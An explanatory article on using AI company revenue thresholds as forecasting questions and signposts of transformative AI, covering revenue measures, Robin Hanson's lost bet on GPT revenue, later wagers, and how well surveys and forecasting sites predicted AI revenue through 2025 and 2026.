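# AI revenue thresholds as forecasting questions and as signs of transformative AI

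## What is a revenue signpost for transformative AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and some look for signposts, which are observable events, named in advance, that would give them reason to change their forecasts. A revenue signpost is an amount of revenue, such as $100 billion a year, that AI companies might reach by a stated date. Forecasters have used such amounts in questions on forecasting websites, in surveys and in bets, and two companies once put a profit figure into a contract.

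### Transformative AI and AGI

The usual definition of transformative AI comes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. His examples, as *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports them, include systems that outperform people in a wide array of jobs and systems that make major contributions to science or engineering. The same paper objects that it is far from obvious how to recognise a change "comparable to the industrial revolution". Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy conceded in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and that this was understandable.

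A related term is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The entry *Transformative AI* on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this debate takes place, defines AGI by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effects on the economy, state power or international security.

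Revenue is an economic effect, so a very large figure would itself be a small part of the transformation. It is only indirect evidence of AGI, because someone has to infer what the systems can do from what customers spent. It also covers only one of the routes to transformation that LessWrong lists. An AI system that changed the balance of military power might never appear in a company's sales.

### Revenue, value added, profit and valuation

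News reports on AI companies move freely between four different sums of money, and a threshold stated in one of them can be far from the same number stated in another. Suppose that a small firm, Larch, sells a program that checks contracts for lawyers. In one calendar year law firms pay Larch $10 million. Larch pays $6 million to a cloud company for computing, $1 million to other suppliers and $4 million to its own staff. An investor buys a tenth of the company for $20 million. Leaving aside tax, interest and worn-out equipment, Larch's figures are these:

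| Measure | Calculation | Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | what customers paid | $10 million |
| Value added | revenue minus purchases from other firms: 10 − 7 | $3 million |
| Profit | value added minus wages: 3 − 4 | −$1 million |
| Valuation | price of a tenth of the company, times ten | $200 million |

Revenue is a better signpost than valuation or profit because it records purchases that customers have already made. Valuation reflects what investors expect a company to earn in future, which is why a loss-making company can be worth twenty times its yearly sales. It can therefore rise because of the same forecast that the signpost is supposed to test. Profit can understate growth in demand, because a firm that spends heavily to grow can report a loss in a year when its customers have doubled their orders.

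Value added matters when people compare AI revenue with the size of an economy. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), in its notes to *Real Gross Domestic Product*, defines GDP as the value of the goods and services an economy produces, less the value of those it uses up in production. GDP is therefore a sum of value added. Adding up revenues gives a larger number because it counts some money more than once. For example, the $6 million that Larch paid for computing is part of both Larch's revenue and the cloud company's. Calling Larch's revenue a "share" of GDP is therefore imprecise, and useful mainly for a sense of scale.

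Revenue figures also differ in the period they cover. Calendar-year revenue is what a firm books between 1 January and 31 December. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is a recent month's revenue times twelve, or a quarter's times four. If Larch's monthly sales climbed steadily from about $270,000 in January to $1.4 million in December, its calendar-year revenue would be the $10 million in the table, but its run rate at the end of the year would be $16.8 million. Official statisticians also annualize figures. BEA's *Visual Essay* (2026) explains that quarterly estimates at annual rates show a quarter's activity as if it continued for a whole year. The difference between the two measures is slight for an economy growing by a few percent a year, but very large for a company that triples in size every year. A forecaster who confuses them can predict the company's growth correctly and still answer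 the question wrong.

### How large the thresholds are

The revenue thresholds in forecasting questions run from $1 billion a year up to the trillions, and the upper ones are easier to grasp when compared with GDP. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), released on 25 November, reported that US GDP in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent from July to September. Applied to second-quarter output of roughly $32.6 trillion a year, that rate gives about $33.1 trillion. The International Monetary Fund's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), issued in April, projects world GDP of $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates.

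| Revenue per year | Compared with US GDP | Compared with world product |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.003% | 0.0008% |
| $10 billion | 0.03% | 0.008% |
| $100 billion | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| $1 trillion | 3% | 0.8% |
| $10 trillion | 30% | 8% |

Market exchange rates are suitable here because AI companies report their sales in dollars. The IMF also values world output at purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. That figure is $222.8 trillion for 2026, and using it would cut every number in the last column by more than 40%.

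Even $100 billion, a vast sum for a young company, is less than a thousandth of world output. By contrast, the $10 trillion in the bottom row is more than the $8.1 trillion by which the IMF expects world output to rise, in current dollars, between 2025 and 2026.

OpenAI's growth gives one measure of how fast a company might move down the table. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, found in *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) that the company's annualized revenue rose from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion by August 2025. Epoch AI fitted a growth rate of 3.2 times a year, with a 90 percent interval of 3.0 to 3.4. At that rate, a company's revenue grows tenfold, which is one row of the table, in about two years. If OpenAI sustained that rate from August 2025, its annualized revenue would reach $10 trillion in the spring of 2031,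 equal to 6 percent of the world output that the IMF projects for that year. Few people would call this a forecast, but it shows that a fast-growing software business can pass several rows by keeping up its growth rate, whereas the last row would also require the economy around it to change.

### Why revenue might follow capability

Large revenue from AI suggests that the systems are capable. A law firm that renews its subscription to Larch has seen the program's work and thinks it is worth the price. If very many firms make the same judgement about AI systems and pay large sums year after year, the systems are probably doing a lot of useful work.

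One can also argue that transformative AI would bring in large revenues. If AI could do most of the work that people do, employers would have strong reason to buy it, and they already spend enormous sums on that work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the world's $126 trillion of annual output goes to pay workers, and that AI systems take over half of their work. If AI companies charged the same price as the workers, they would take in about $32 trillion a year. At a tenth of the price they would take in $3.2 trillion, and at a hundredth, $320 billion, unless the lower prices led buyers to order much more work.

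The amount of work is the same in all three cases, but the revenue differs by a factor of a hundred. This is a weakness in the second argument. *Introduction to "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes the transition as a move from an economy where human intelligence is the bottleneck to one where intelligence is abundant and easy to reproduce. Abundant things tend to be cheap, so this description makes low prices quite likely. If several companies sold equally capable systems, competition could push the price down towards the cost of computing, and most of the benefit would go to buyers and not show up in the sellers' revenue.

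Small revenue could mislead in other ways too. A company might have finished a very capable system last month, or might keep it for its own research. Businesses may take years to reorganise their work around a tool they could in principle use today. But small revenue is evidence against the claim that such systems have been on general sale for some time at a price anywhere near a worker's wage.

Large revenue can also mislead. A billion people paying $100 a year for a chatbot they enjoy would bring in $100 billion a year, even if the chatbot couldn't do any one person's job. The second argument also doesn't work in reverse, because a trillion dollars a year could come from something short of transformative AI even if transformative AI were certain to bring in that much. How strongly a revenue figure points to transformative AI depends on how likely ordinary commercial success is to produce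 the same figure, which becomes less plausible further down the table.

Forecasters could already measure AI progress with benchmark scores, which are results on fixed sets of problems in areas such as mathematics and programming. Benchmarks are cheap to run, and a researcher can score a new model on the day it comes out. But the developer knows what kind of problem to expect and can train for it, and sometimes the problems themselves end up in the training data. A high score is then weaker evidence than it seems to an outsider of how well the model does work that nobody has turned into a test. Revenue is much harder to train for, because buyers set the tasks, mostly in private, and stop paying when the results are no good. Revenue also has no maximum, so it can keep growing after models answer nearly every question on a benchmark.

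Revenue can be gamed. A company can raise its sales without improving its model by discounting below cost, advertising, or bundling AI with a product that people already buy. The public also learns revenue totals mostly from the sellers. Epoch AI assembles its figures from executives' statements, press releases and news reports, often based on insiders' accounts, and grades each figure as "Confident" or "Likely". Its researchers warn that companies may misstate their performance, on purpose or through different accounting practices. Revenue also comes late, after a product has gone on sale and customers have tried it. For these reasons, forecasters have used revenue alongside benchmarks.

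### What a forecaster can lose

A revenue threshold tests someone's judgement only if they have committed to a view of it beforehand. People can do this in several ways, which differ considerably in the consequences of being wrong.

The method with the lowest stakes is a survey with later scoring. An organiser asks a group of people for probabilities, waits until the date has passed, and then grades the answers. One common grade is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability, x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is q but states p should expect a penalty of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. A poor score damages a respondent's reputation somewhat,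 or has no effect if the survey was anonymous.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, applies the same principle continuously. Users post probabilities, revise them whenever they like, and gain or lose points, and with them standing on the site, under a formula that also rewards honest answers. A typical example is Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic have revenue of at least $100B in 2027?* (2025). It opened on 11 June 2025 and closes on 1 July 2027, halfway through the year it asks about, with resolution due on 3 January 2028. The community prediction has stood at 82.5 percent, but that figure came from only two forecasters. Under the Brier score, one person who answered 82.5 percent would receive a penalty of 0.03 if the question resolved yes and 0.68 if it resolved no.

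On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents then corresponds to a probability of about 30 percent. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses play money. Real money gives traders a reason to be careful, but it distorts the prices of contracts on distant events. A trader who could earn 4 percent interest elsewhere should pay no more than 89 cents for a contract certain to pay $1 in three years, unless the exchange pays interest on the money tied up. A reader who took that price for a probability would think a certain event had only an 89 percent chance of happening.

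A contract trigger is a clause in a commercial agreement that changes rights or payments once a figure passes a stated level. The 2023 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI contained one, set at about $100 billion in total profits for investors. Such a clause works without a forecast, though each side presumably had one in mind when it signed. The stakes are much larger than in any public market, since a company may lose its rights to a technology. The parties also have some power over the result, because they keep the accounts and whichever of them stands to lose has a strong reason to dispute the number.

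In a private bet, two people agree on a statement, a date and their stakes. A bettor who puts up $100 to win $300 breaks even on average if the event has a 25 percent chance, because 0.25 × $300 equals 0.75 × $100. Taking the bet shows that she thinks the chance is above 25 percent, but not how far above. The loser pays in cash, and if the two have published their terms, as the economist Robin Hanson did with a bet on AI revenue, other people can also see who was wrong.

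## Who has bet on AI revenue, and how did the bets turn out?

In 2020 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, bet that the GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, and he lost. Others have since bet, or tried to bet, on AI revenue collapsing and on how fast it will grow.

### Hanson's bet on the GPT models

Hanson made his bet shortly after OpenAI first opened its models to outside users. In June 2020 OpenAI released an API, a service that lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive a reply, as a trial that it expected to last about two months. In *Delegate a forecast*, a 2020 forum post in which a forecaster took requests, someone asked by what year the API would have earned a total of $100 million, if it ever did. That was a tenth of Hanson's threshold. The forecaster put the chance that OpenAI would turn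 the API into a commercial product at 94 percent, rather than higher, because a public backlash might prevent it.

Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet that the GPT line* (2020) opened on 22 August 2020 and drew 360 forecasters. Its title gives the terms of the bet but not the odds or who took the other side. Without the odds, we can't tell from the bet how confident Hanson was.

His reasoning is clearer in a set of wagers that he had offered six years earlier. Hanson (2014), in *AI Boom Bet Offers*, was answering predictions that software would soon take over many jobs. People had heard such warnings every few decades for centuries, he wrote. If this one were right, employers would buy much more software, and they would also buy more computers to run it on. Spending on computer hardware would then rise as a share of the US economy. That share had fallen from 2.3 percent in 1997 to 1.56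 percent in 2012, and Hanson offered 20-to-1 odds that it would not rise above 5 percent by 2025. He offered odds on three other statistics too:

| US statistic | Level when Hanson wrote | Hanson loses if, by 2025, it is | Odds he gave | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and electronics hardware, share of economy | 1.56% (2012) | above 5% | 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| Workers' share of income | 58% | below 40% | 12 to 1 | 7.7% |
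| Computer science and engineering, share of college majors | 7.9% (2010) | above 15% | 8 to 1 | 11.1% |
| Computer science majors | 43,000 (2010) | above 200,000 | 10 to 1 | 9.1% |

The last column gives the chance of losing at which Hanson would break even, which is 1 ÷ 21 at odds of 20 to 1. Chris Hallquist took the bet on workers' income, staking $100 against Hanson's $1,200, and someone else took the hardware bet for $50. On 1 January 2025 Hanson added a note saying that he had won but that Hallquist was nowhere to be found, which is a risk with private bets.

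Hanson admitted in 2014 that betting directly on demand for software would be better, but he thought the statistics were hard to find. The 2020 bet used a statistic of that kind, OpenAI's sales.

Many well-informed people would have thought Hanson's side of the bet reasonable when he took it. The Metaculus forecast for him was down to 1 percent by October 2024 and 0.1 percent when the revenue question closed on 1 January 2025, but over the full four years forecasters gave him, very roughly, one chance in three. This estimate comes from the community's baseline score of 45.4. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), averaged over time, where p is the probability forecasters gave to the actual outcome, so 45.4 corresponds to a p of about 68 percent. If forecasters had already cut Hanson's chance to 1 percent by the end of August 2023, when news of OpenAI's growth came out,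 their average for the three years before that must have been around 40 percent.

### When revenue passed $1 billion

OpenAI's revenue grew suddenly after it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Traders on Manifold's *Will OpenAI have $1 billion in revenue in 2025?* could draw on a headline of 29 August 2023 that put the company on course for $1 billion a year, up from $28 million in 2022. Another Manifold page, *When will OpenAI’s revenue run rate exceed $10B?*, cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who put the run rate at $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024. Fortune (2024) reported monthly revenue of $300 million in August 2024, up 1,700 percent since the start of 2023, which implies about $17 million a month at the start.

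The bet concerned total revenue before 2025, so a run rate of $1 billion did not settle it. If revenue grew smoothly between these points, it came to about $0.8 billion in 2023, and the total passed $1 billion early in 2024. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* gives 2023 as the year revenue first exceeded $1 billion. Either way, Hanson had lost most of a year before the deadline. OpenAI expected another $3.7 billion in 2024, according to Fortune, so the final total was probably more than four times his threshold.

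Of the $3.7 billion, OpenAI expected $2.7 billion to come from ChatGPT, a consumer product that few people foresaw in 2020, and $1 billion from its other business. That other business would have reached the threshold in 2024 more or less by itself, so ChatGPT's revenue doesn't fully explain the loss, although ChatGPT's fame presumably helped to sell OpenAI's other products.

### What the loss showed about Hanson's view

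Hanson expected AI to pay off slowly in the market, and he thought that machines with general human ability were a long way off. When he was asked in AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson* whether people should be working to reduce the risks of advanced AI, he said it was probably not the right time, whatever effort they were putting in.

The bet tested only the claim about slow payoff, and the result counts clearly against it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of Hanson's long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, judges each prediction by whose followers the outcome would have surprised more. OpenAI's sales would have badly surprised anyone who had relied on Hanson's bet to picture the early 2020s. In a conversation that Epoch AI published, a researcher with long timelines also described his revenue forecast as one of the predictions on which he had been too conservative.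 He recalled saying that leading AI companies might take in $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years' time, and he now expected that for 2028 or 2029.

The result did little to weaken the claim about human-level ability. A company can sell $1 billion of software that does only a few things well, and many have. Epoch AI notes that Google and Uber each grew from under $1 billion in revenue to over $10 billion in three years, but people didn't take that growth as a sign that either had built a general intelligence. The $1 billion threshold was also far lower than the ones Hanson chose in 2014. It is about 0.003 percent of US GDP, while his hardware bet set the threshold at 5 percent. He could therefore lose a bet on one company's sales and still win a bet on the whole economy within the same few years.

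Hanson's debate with Yudkowsky, which began in 2008, was mostly about matters other than revenue, such as whether one AI system might improve itself fast enough to leave the rest of the world behind. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds that Hanson did a little better overall on the predictions that can now be checked. He was right, for example, that AI developers would converge on similar designs and that computing power would matter a great deal. He was wrong about Cyc, a database of hand-written facts that he thought was a promising route to machine intelligence. None of these predictions depended on how much customers would pay for AI.

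Hanson's bet with Matthew Barnett comes closer to the question of human-level ability. Hanson wins if "ems", human brains scanned and run on computers, arrive before AGI that programmers built from scratch. The forecast on Barnett's question gave him a 3 percent chance of winning. But this bet is also about which technology comes first, so it doesn't directly test how soon either will come.

Hanson's views have not changed much. While the revenue bet was still running, he told Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, that he put the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world below 1 percent. After losing, he wrote that transformative AI would probably come eventually, though perhaps not before a falling population pauses innovation. A reader suggested a wager on unemployment or on AI's economic impact at the end of the decade, and Hanson replied that he would bet on both staying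 close to their usual ranges. This is the kind of bet he won before, on figures so large that one company's success barely changes them.

### A bet on a crash

In 2025 a forum writer who posts as Remmelt made the opposite kind of bet, that existing AI revenue would largely disappear. Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus Abramovitch's $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt breaks even on average if the chance of a crash is 16.7 percent (5,000 ÷ 30,000), so presumably Remmelt thought the chance was higher than that and Abramovitch thought it was lower.

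The two defined a crash by revenue and left out share prices. At least two of these three conditions have to hold:

| Company | Condition | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | revenue for 2025 or 2026 below $1.6 billion | $12.4 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Anthropic | revenue for 2025 or 2026 below $400 million | run rate above $65 billion at the end of July 2026 |
| Nvidia | data-center revenue below $8.5 billion in any quarter from Q3 2025 to Q4 2026 | $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026 |

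OpenAI's revenue has been too high to meet the condition for a crash in either 2025 or 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the company made about $6 billion from August to December 2025 alone, and Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s revenue is ‘well more’ than reports*, reports its chief executive's claim of well over $13 billion a year. For 2026, Sacra's *OpenAI*, a profile written for investors, gives revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. The first quarter's revenue alone was more than three times the threshold for the year.

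Remmelt is almost certain to lose. The OpenAI condition can no longer help, so winning requires both of the others. The Anthropic figure comes from an August 2026 Reuters report that cited a single source, but only a very large error would change the result. One month at that rate brings in $5.4 billion, more than thirteen times the threshold for a whole year. For the remaining condition to be met, Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, would have to lose over 90 percent of its data-center sales within months.

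The terms made the bet hard for Remmelt to win. OpenAI had expected $3.7 billion in revenue in 2024, so its revenue could have fallen by half without meeting the condition. A calendar-year total also reacts slowly to a crash, because if the crash comes in autumn, revenue from spring and summer still counts.

More importantly, AI investors could suffer a crash even while AI revenue kept rising. Epoch AI points out that companies have borrowed and built on the assumption that OpenAI will become valuable enough, soon enough, to cover the debt. It adds that in several earlier technology booms, slower returns than investors expected were enough to cause a bust. If OpenAI had merely stopped growing in 2025, lenders and shareholders might have lost enormous sums, and Remmelt would still have owed Abramovitch $5,000. Abramovitch's likely win is therefore good evidence that demand for AI did not collapse,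 but much weaker evidence that the industry's debts and share prices were sound.

### Bets that nobody settled on

People who disagree sharply about AI often fail to find a revenue figure to bet on. In a long exchange in 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another researcher on the risks of advanced AI, looked for predictions on which their views would differ, but they did not agree on a revenue bet. Yudkowsky said that Christiano expected growth to continue smoothly until it had transformed the world, while he himself expected business as usual until a sudden end.

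Yudkowsky gave two reasons why such bets were hard to find. He and Christiano both tended to forecast the next few years by extending straight lines, so they had little to disagree about on near-term figures. Yudkowsky also cared much less than Christiano about sums of money, such as the amount invested in the chipmaker Intel, and had not tried to become an expert on them. Still, he was impatient with predictions claimed only in hindsight, and told Christiano that it was not enough to say afterwards that GPT-3 had been no surprise.

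A revenue bet would also have tested Christiano's view more than Yudkowsky's. If AI transforms the economy through smooth growth, as Christiano expects, AI companies should earn very large sums well before the transformation is complete, so low revenue just before it would be strong evidence against him. High revenue would be much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, because a sudden change could as easily follow years of good sales as poor ones. Yudkowsky also could not collect his winnings if he were right that AI will kill everyone.

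In 2026 a sceptic who posts as Yarrow came closer to an agreement. Yarrow offered to bet that Anthropic's revenue would grow more slowly over the next year than over the previous three, and would win if the company's annualized revenue was below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. For Yarrow to lose, revenue would have to triple in ten months from the $65 billion that Reuters reported for July 2026. A reader called Josh, who put the chance of passing the threshold at 60 to 70 percent, accepted for $20, payable to a charity of the winner's choice.

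Josh also asked to change the terms so that revenue of $50 billion in the second quarter of 2027 would count too, because Anthropic would probably be a listed company by then and would publish quarterly results. Yarrow liked the idea of reliable reporting but wanted to recheck the arithmetic behind the threshold. On 20 July 2026 Yarrow wrote that the two had been working out the details by email and had finalized nothing.

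The stake was deliberately small. Yarrow argued that nobody can enforce a large private bet in court, and that the point was to make people commit publicly to a dated prediction. Others have bet larger sums on different measures. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two allies put $60,000 against $240,000 on a surge in US GDP per person.

Another reader asked Yarrow why a sceptic would not simply short Nvidia, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. One reply was that a short seller faces unlimited losses, and can go broke if the shares fall a year later than expected. Someone who bets on revenue knows the largest possible loss in advance, and does not have to guess what other investors will think of the company in the meantime.

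## How well have forecasters predicted AI revenue?

Surveys and forecasting sites have asked many people to predict AI revenue, and several of those questions have now resolved. In the largest survey, forecasters came close on most benchmark scores for the end of 2025, but they expected only about half the annualized revenue that the leading AI companies reached.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

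AI Digest (2025), a publication that explains AI progress to general readers, ran a forecasting survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. After filtering, the survey had 421 respondents. They could skip any question, and 317 answered the one on revenue.

The respondents seemed more likely than most groups to overestimate AI companies' sales, because most of them already took fast AI progress seriously. AI Digest recruited them largely through its newsletter and posts on X, according to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. About 73 percent said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that such machines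 would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

The revenue question was about the combined "publicly reported annualized revenues" of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by 31 December 2025. AI Digest gave respondents starting figures that totalled $4.7 billion: $3.6 billion for OpenAI in August 2024, a projected $1 billion for Anthropic by the end of 2024, and $100 million for xAI in November. After the survey closed, xAI bought the social network X, so the organisers decided to count only an estimate of AI revenue for xAI.

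The median forecast was $16 billion and the result was $30.4 billion. The same people's forecasts for five benchmarks were much better:

| Question | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
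| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Combined annualized revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |

The last column divides the actual rise by the forecast rise. This makes the comparison fairer, because a forecast of 62 percent on a test can be too low by at most 38 points, while revenue has no upper limit. Forecasters still did worst on revenue by this measure.

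Respondents were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Only 57.7 percent of the 111 revenue ranges contained it, compared with 70 to 87 percent of the ranges on the benchmarks.

The benchmark forecasts are a little less impressive than they look in the table. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported FrontierMath score of 24 percent, up from a previous best of 2 percent. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 percent above it afterwards. The combined forecast of 40 percent was nearly perfect partly because these two errors cancelled out. On Cybench, AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35 percent, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent.

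Although respondents underestimated spending on AI, they overestimated public worry about it. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6 percent did.

### Why the revenue forecast was too low

The result was 1.9 times the forecast. Part of that comes from the starting figure, because OpenAI's $3.6 billion was four months old when the year began. Epoch AI later put the true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, made up of $5.5 billion for OpenAI and $0.9 billion for Anthropic. Part comes from growth. A forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the figure that respondents saw, and actual revenue grew by a factor of 4.75 from the correct one. The two errors multiply:

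30.4 ÷ 16 = (6.4 ÷ 4.7) × (4.75 ÷ 3.4) = 1.36 × 1.40 = 1.9

The old starting figure and the faster growth account for almost equal shares of the error if respondents treated $4.7 billion as a figure for December. But if they noticed that OpenAI's number was from August, they would have been forecasting about sixteen months of growth, and a factor of 3.4 over sixteen months is a factor of 2.5 over twelve. At that rate, $4.7 billion in August becomes $6.4 billion in December, which is correct, and $16 billion a year later. These respondents' error would have come entirely from underestimating growth in 2025.

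Epoch AI also attributes the gap mainly to the companies' extraordinarily fast growth. It first considers whether respondents misread the question and forecast the revenue booked during 2025, which would be smaller than annualized revenue. Of the 33 who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue, only two referred to full-year revenue, and the rest were vague. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project added that the starting figures were annualized. Anyone who simply multiplied them by a growth factor would have reached the same forecast under either reading. Epoch AI then considers whether the old starting figure explains the gap. Many respondents wrote of revenue growing two to three times a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, still far short of actual revenue.

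Most respondents seem to have underused one piece of information in the survey materials. OpenAI had projected revenue of $11.6 billion for the whole of 2025, and AI Digest pointed out that its annualized revenue at the end of the year would then have to be higher than that. If OpenAI's annualized revenue started the year at $5.5 billion and grew by the same dollar amount every month, it would have to reach $17.7 billion for the year's revenue to total $11.6 billion. With steady percentage growth, it would have to reach about $21 billion. Either figure exceeds the median forecast for all three companies combined. Respondents may have taken $11.6 billion as an estimate of OpenAI's annualized revenue in December and added a few billion for the others, which gives almost exactly $16 billion. They had some reason to doubt a projection that a company had made while raising money, but OpenAI's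 annualized revenue did reach roughly $21 billion by the end of 2025.

Anthropic accounts for most of the surprise that remains after correcting the starting figure. If both companies had grown by the factor of 3.4 implied by the median forecast, OpenAI would have finished the year at $18.7 billion and Anthropic at $3.1 billion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic at $9 billion at the end of the year. Anthropic beat this corrected forecast by about $6 billion and OpenAI by a little over $2 billion, although Anthropic had begun the year with one-sixth of OpenAI's revenue.

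### Cotra's forecast and her review of it

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on AI timelines, came third in the survey overall. In her review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she says she "completely bombed" the revenue question, having forecast about $17 billion on 13 December 2024. She was somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she notes is the reverse of the common view that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical usefulness.

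A bad forecast can be hard to diagnose, even for the person who made it. Cotra remembered misreading the question as one about revenue for the whole year. Total revenue for 2025 turned out to be very close to $17 billion, so at first she thought she had given a good answer to the wrong question. She then realised that she must have multiplied the organisers' starting figure by a growth factor she found reasonable. The misreading would not have affected that calculation, so the close match with the full-year total was a coincidence.

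Cotra's best guess was that the starting figure had been too low. A friend who had looked into it told her that the real figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Her forecast was about 3.6 times the $4.7 billion that respondents saw, and multiplying $6.4 billion by the same factor gives roughly $23 billion. The actual result was 1.3 times that amount, compared with 1.8 times her original forecast. She described such a forecast as "only somewhat too bearish", which seems fair given that the companies' combined revenue more than quadrupled in a year.

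### What forecasting sites expected

Forecasters on Metaculus did much better on the same revenue question when they could revise their answers. *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (Metaculus, 2025) took forecasts for only eight days in February 2025. Its nine forecasters had a median forecast of $18.2 billion, and gave a 25 percent chance to anything above $26.2 billion and 4.7 percent to anything above $40 billion. The result of $30.4 billion surprised them, but it was well within the range they thought possible.

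An earlier version, Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), stayed open from December 2024 until the end of 2025. By August 2025 the estimate of its 13 forecasters had risen to $29.9 billion, within 2 percent of the result. Anyone who followed the news could see roughly where the total was heading by then, four months before the deadline. The total was therefore harder to predict in the first half of the year, when Anthropic was growing faster than most people expected.

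Even the present level of revenue can be hard to estimate. MaxR (2023), in *What will OpenAI's estimated Annual Recurring Revenue (ARR) be in 2024?*, asked Metaculus users for a figure that OpenAI did not regularly publish. When the question closed on 31 December 2024, the combined estimate of its 12 forecasters was $4.07 billion. The question still had no official resolution in November 2025. The estimate was about a quarter too low if judged against Epoch AI's later figure of $5.5 billion for the end of 2024, and slightly too high if judged against the $3.6 billion reported in August 2024. Because the question closed at the end of the year it covered, any shortfall came from the delay before outsiders learn what a private company earns.

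The play-money traders on Manifold did better when forecasting OpenAI's revenue alone. On *When will OpenAI’s revenue run rate exceed $10B?*, traders around the autumn of 2024 gave a 40 percent chance that this would happen by the end of June 2025 and a 63 percent chance by the end of September, which put their median date in the third quarter. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $13 billion in August 2025, so it had passed $10 billion by then.

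Traders disagreed about how fast OpenAI's revenue would grow. Aschenbrenner, whose run-rate figures opened the question, had written that revenue was doubling about every six months and would reach about $10 billion by late 2024 or early 2025. That was too fast, since OpenAI was only a little over halfway there at the end of 2024. One trader who bet against an early date argued that revenue had grown by just 50 percent in the previous six months, that competitors such as Google could take users from ChatGPT, and that software developers could easily switch to another company's models. Another complained that Aschenbrenner had mistaken the early part of an S-shaped curve for endless exponential growth. Revenue that doubled once a year would reach $10 billion in the first half of 2026, which proved too slow. The market price settled between the fast and slow forecasts and was more accurate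 than either.

Traders on Manifold's *Will OpenAI reach $12B annualized revenue by end of 2025?* at one point gave a 72 percent chance of yes. OpenAI passed $12 billion more than four months before the deadline, so that forecast had a Brier score of 0.08. This is a good score, but traders had reason to be more confident. One commenter had already noted that OpenAI was projecting $11.6 billion for the full year, and a growing company with that much revenue in a year will almost certainly finish it at an annual rate above $12 billion.

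### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Several forecasts resolve on 31 December 2026, and by early December the companies' revenue was high enough to give a good idea of the results. The revenue reports vary in reliability, particularly for OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources on 29 September who said that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, quotes a November interview in which Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that the company had ended September at close to $50 billion in annualized revenue. The article's sources also put the figure at $50 billion at the end of November. Mills's sources may have counted something different, but a forecaster who relied on them would have started from a figure about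 40 percent too high.

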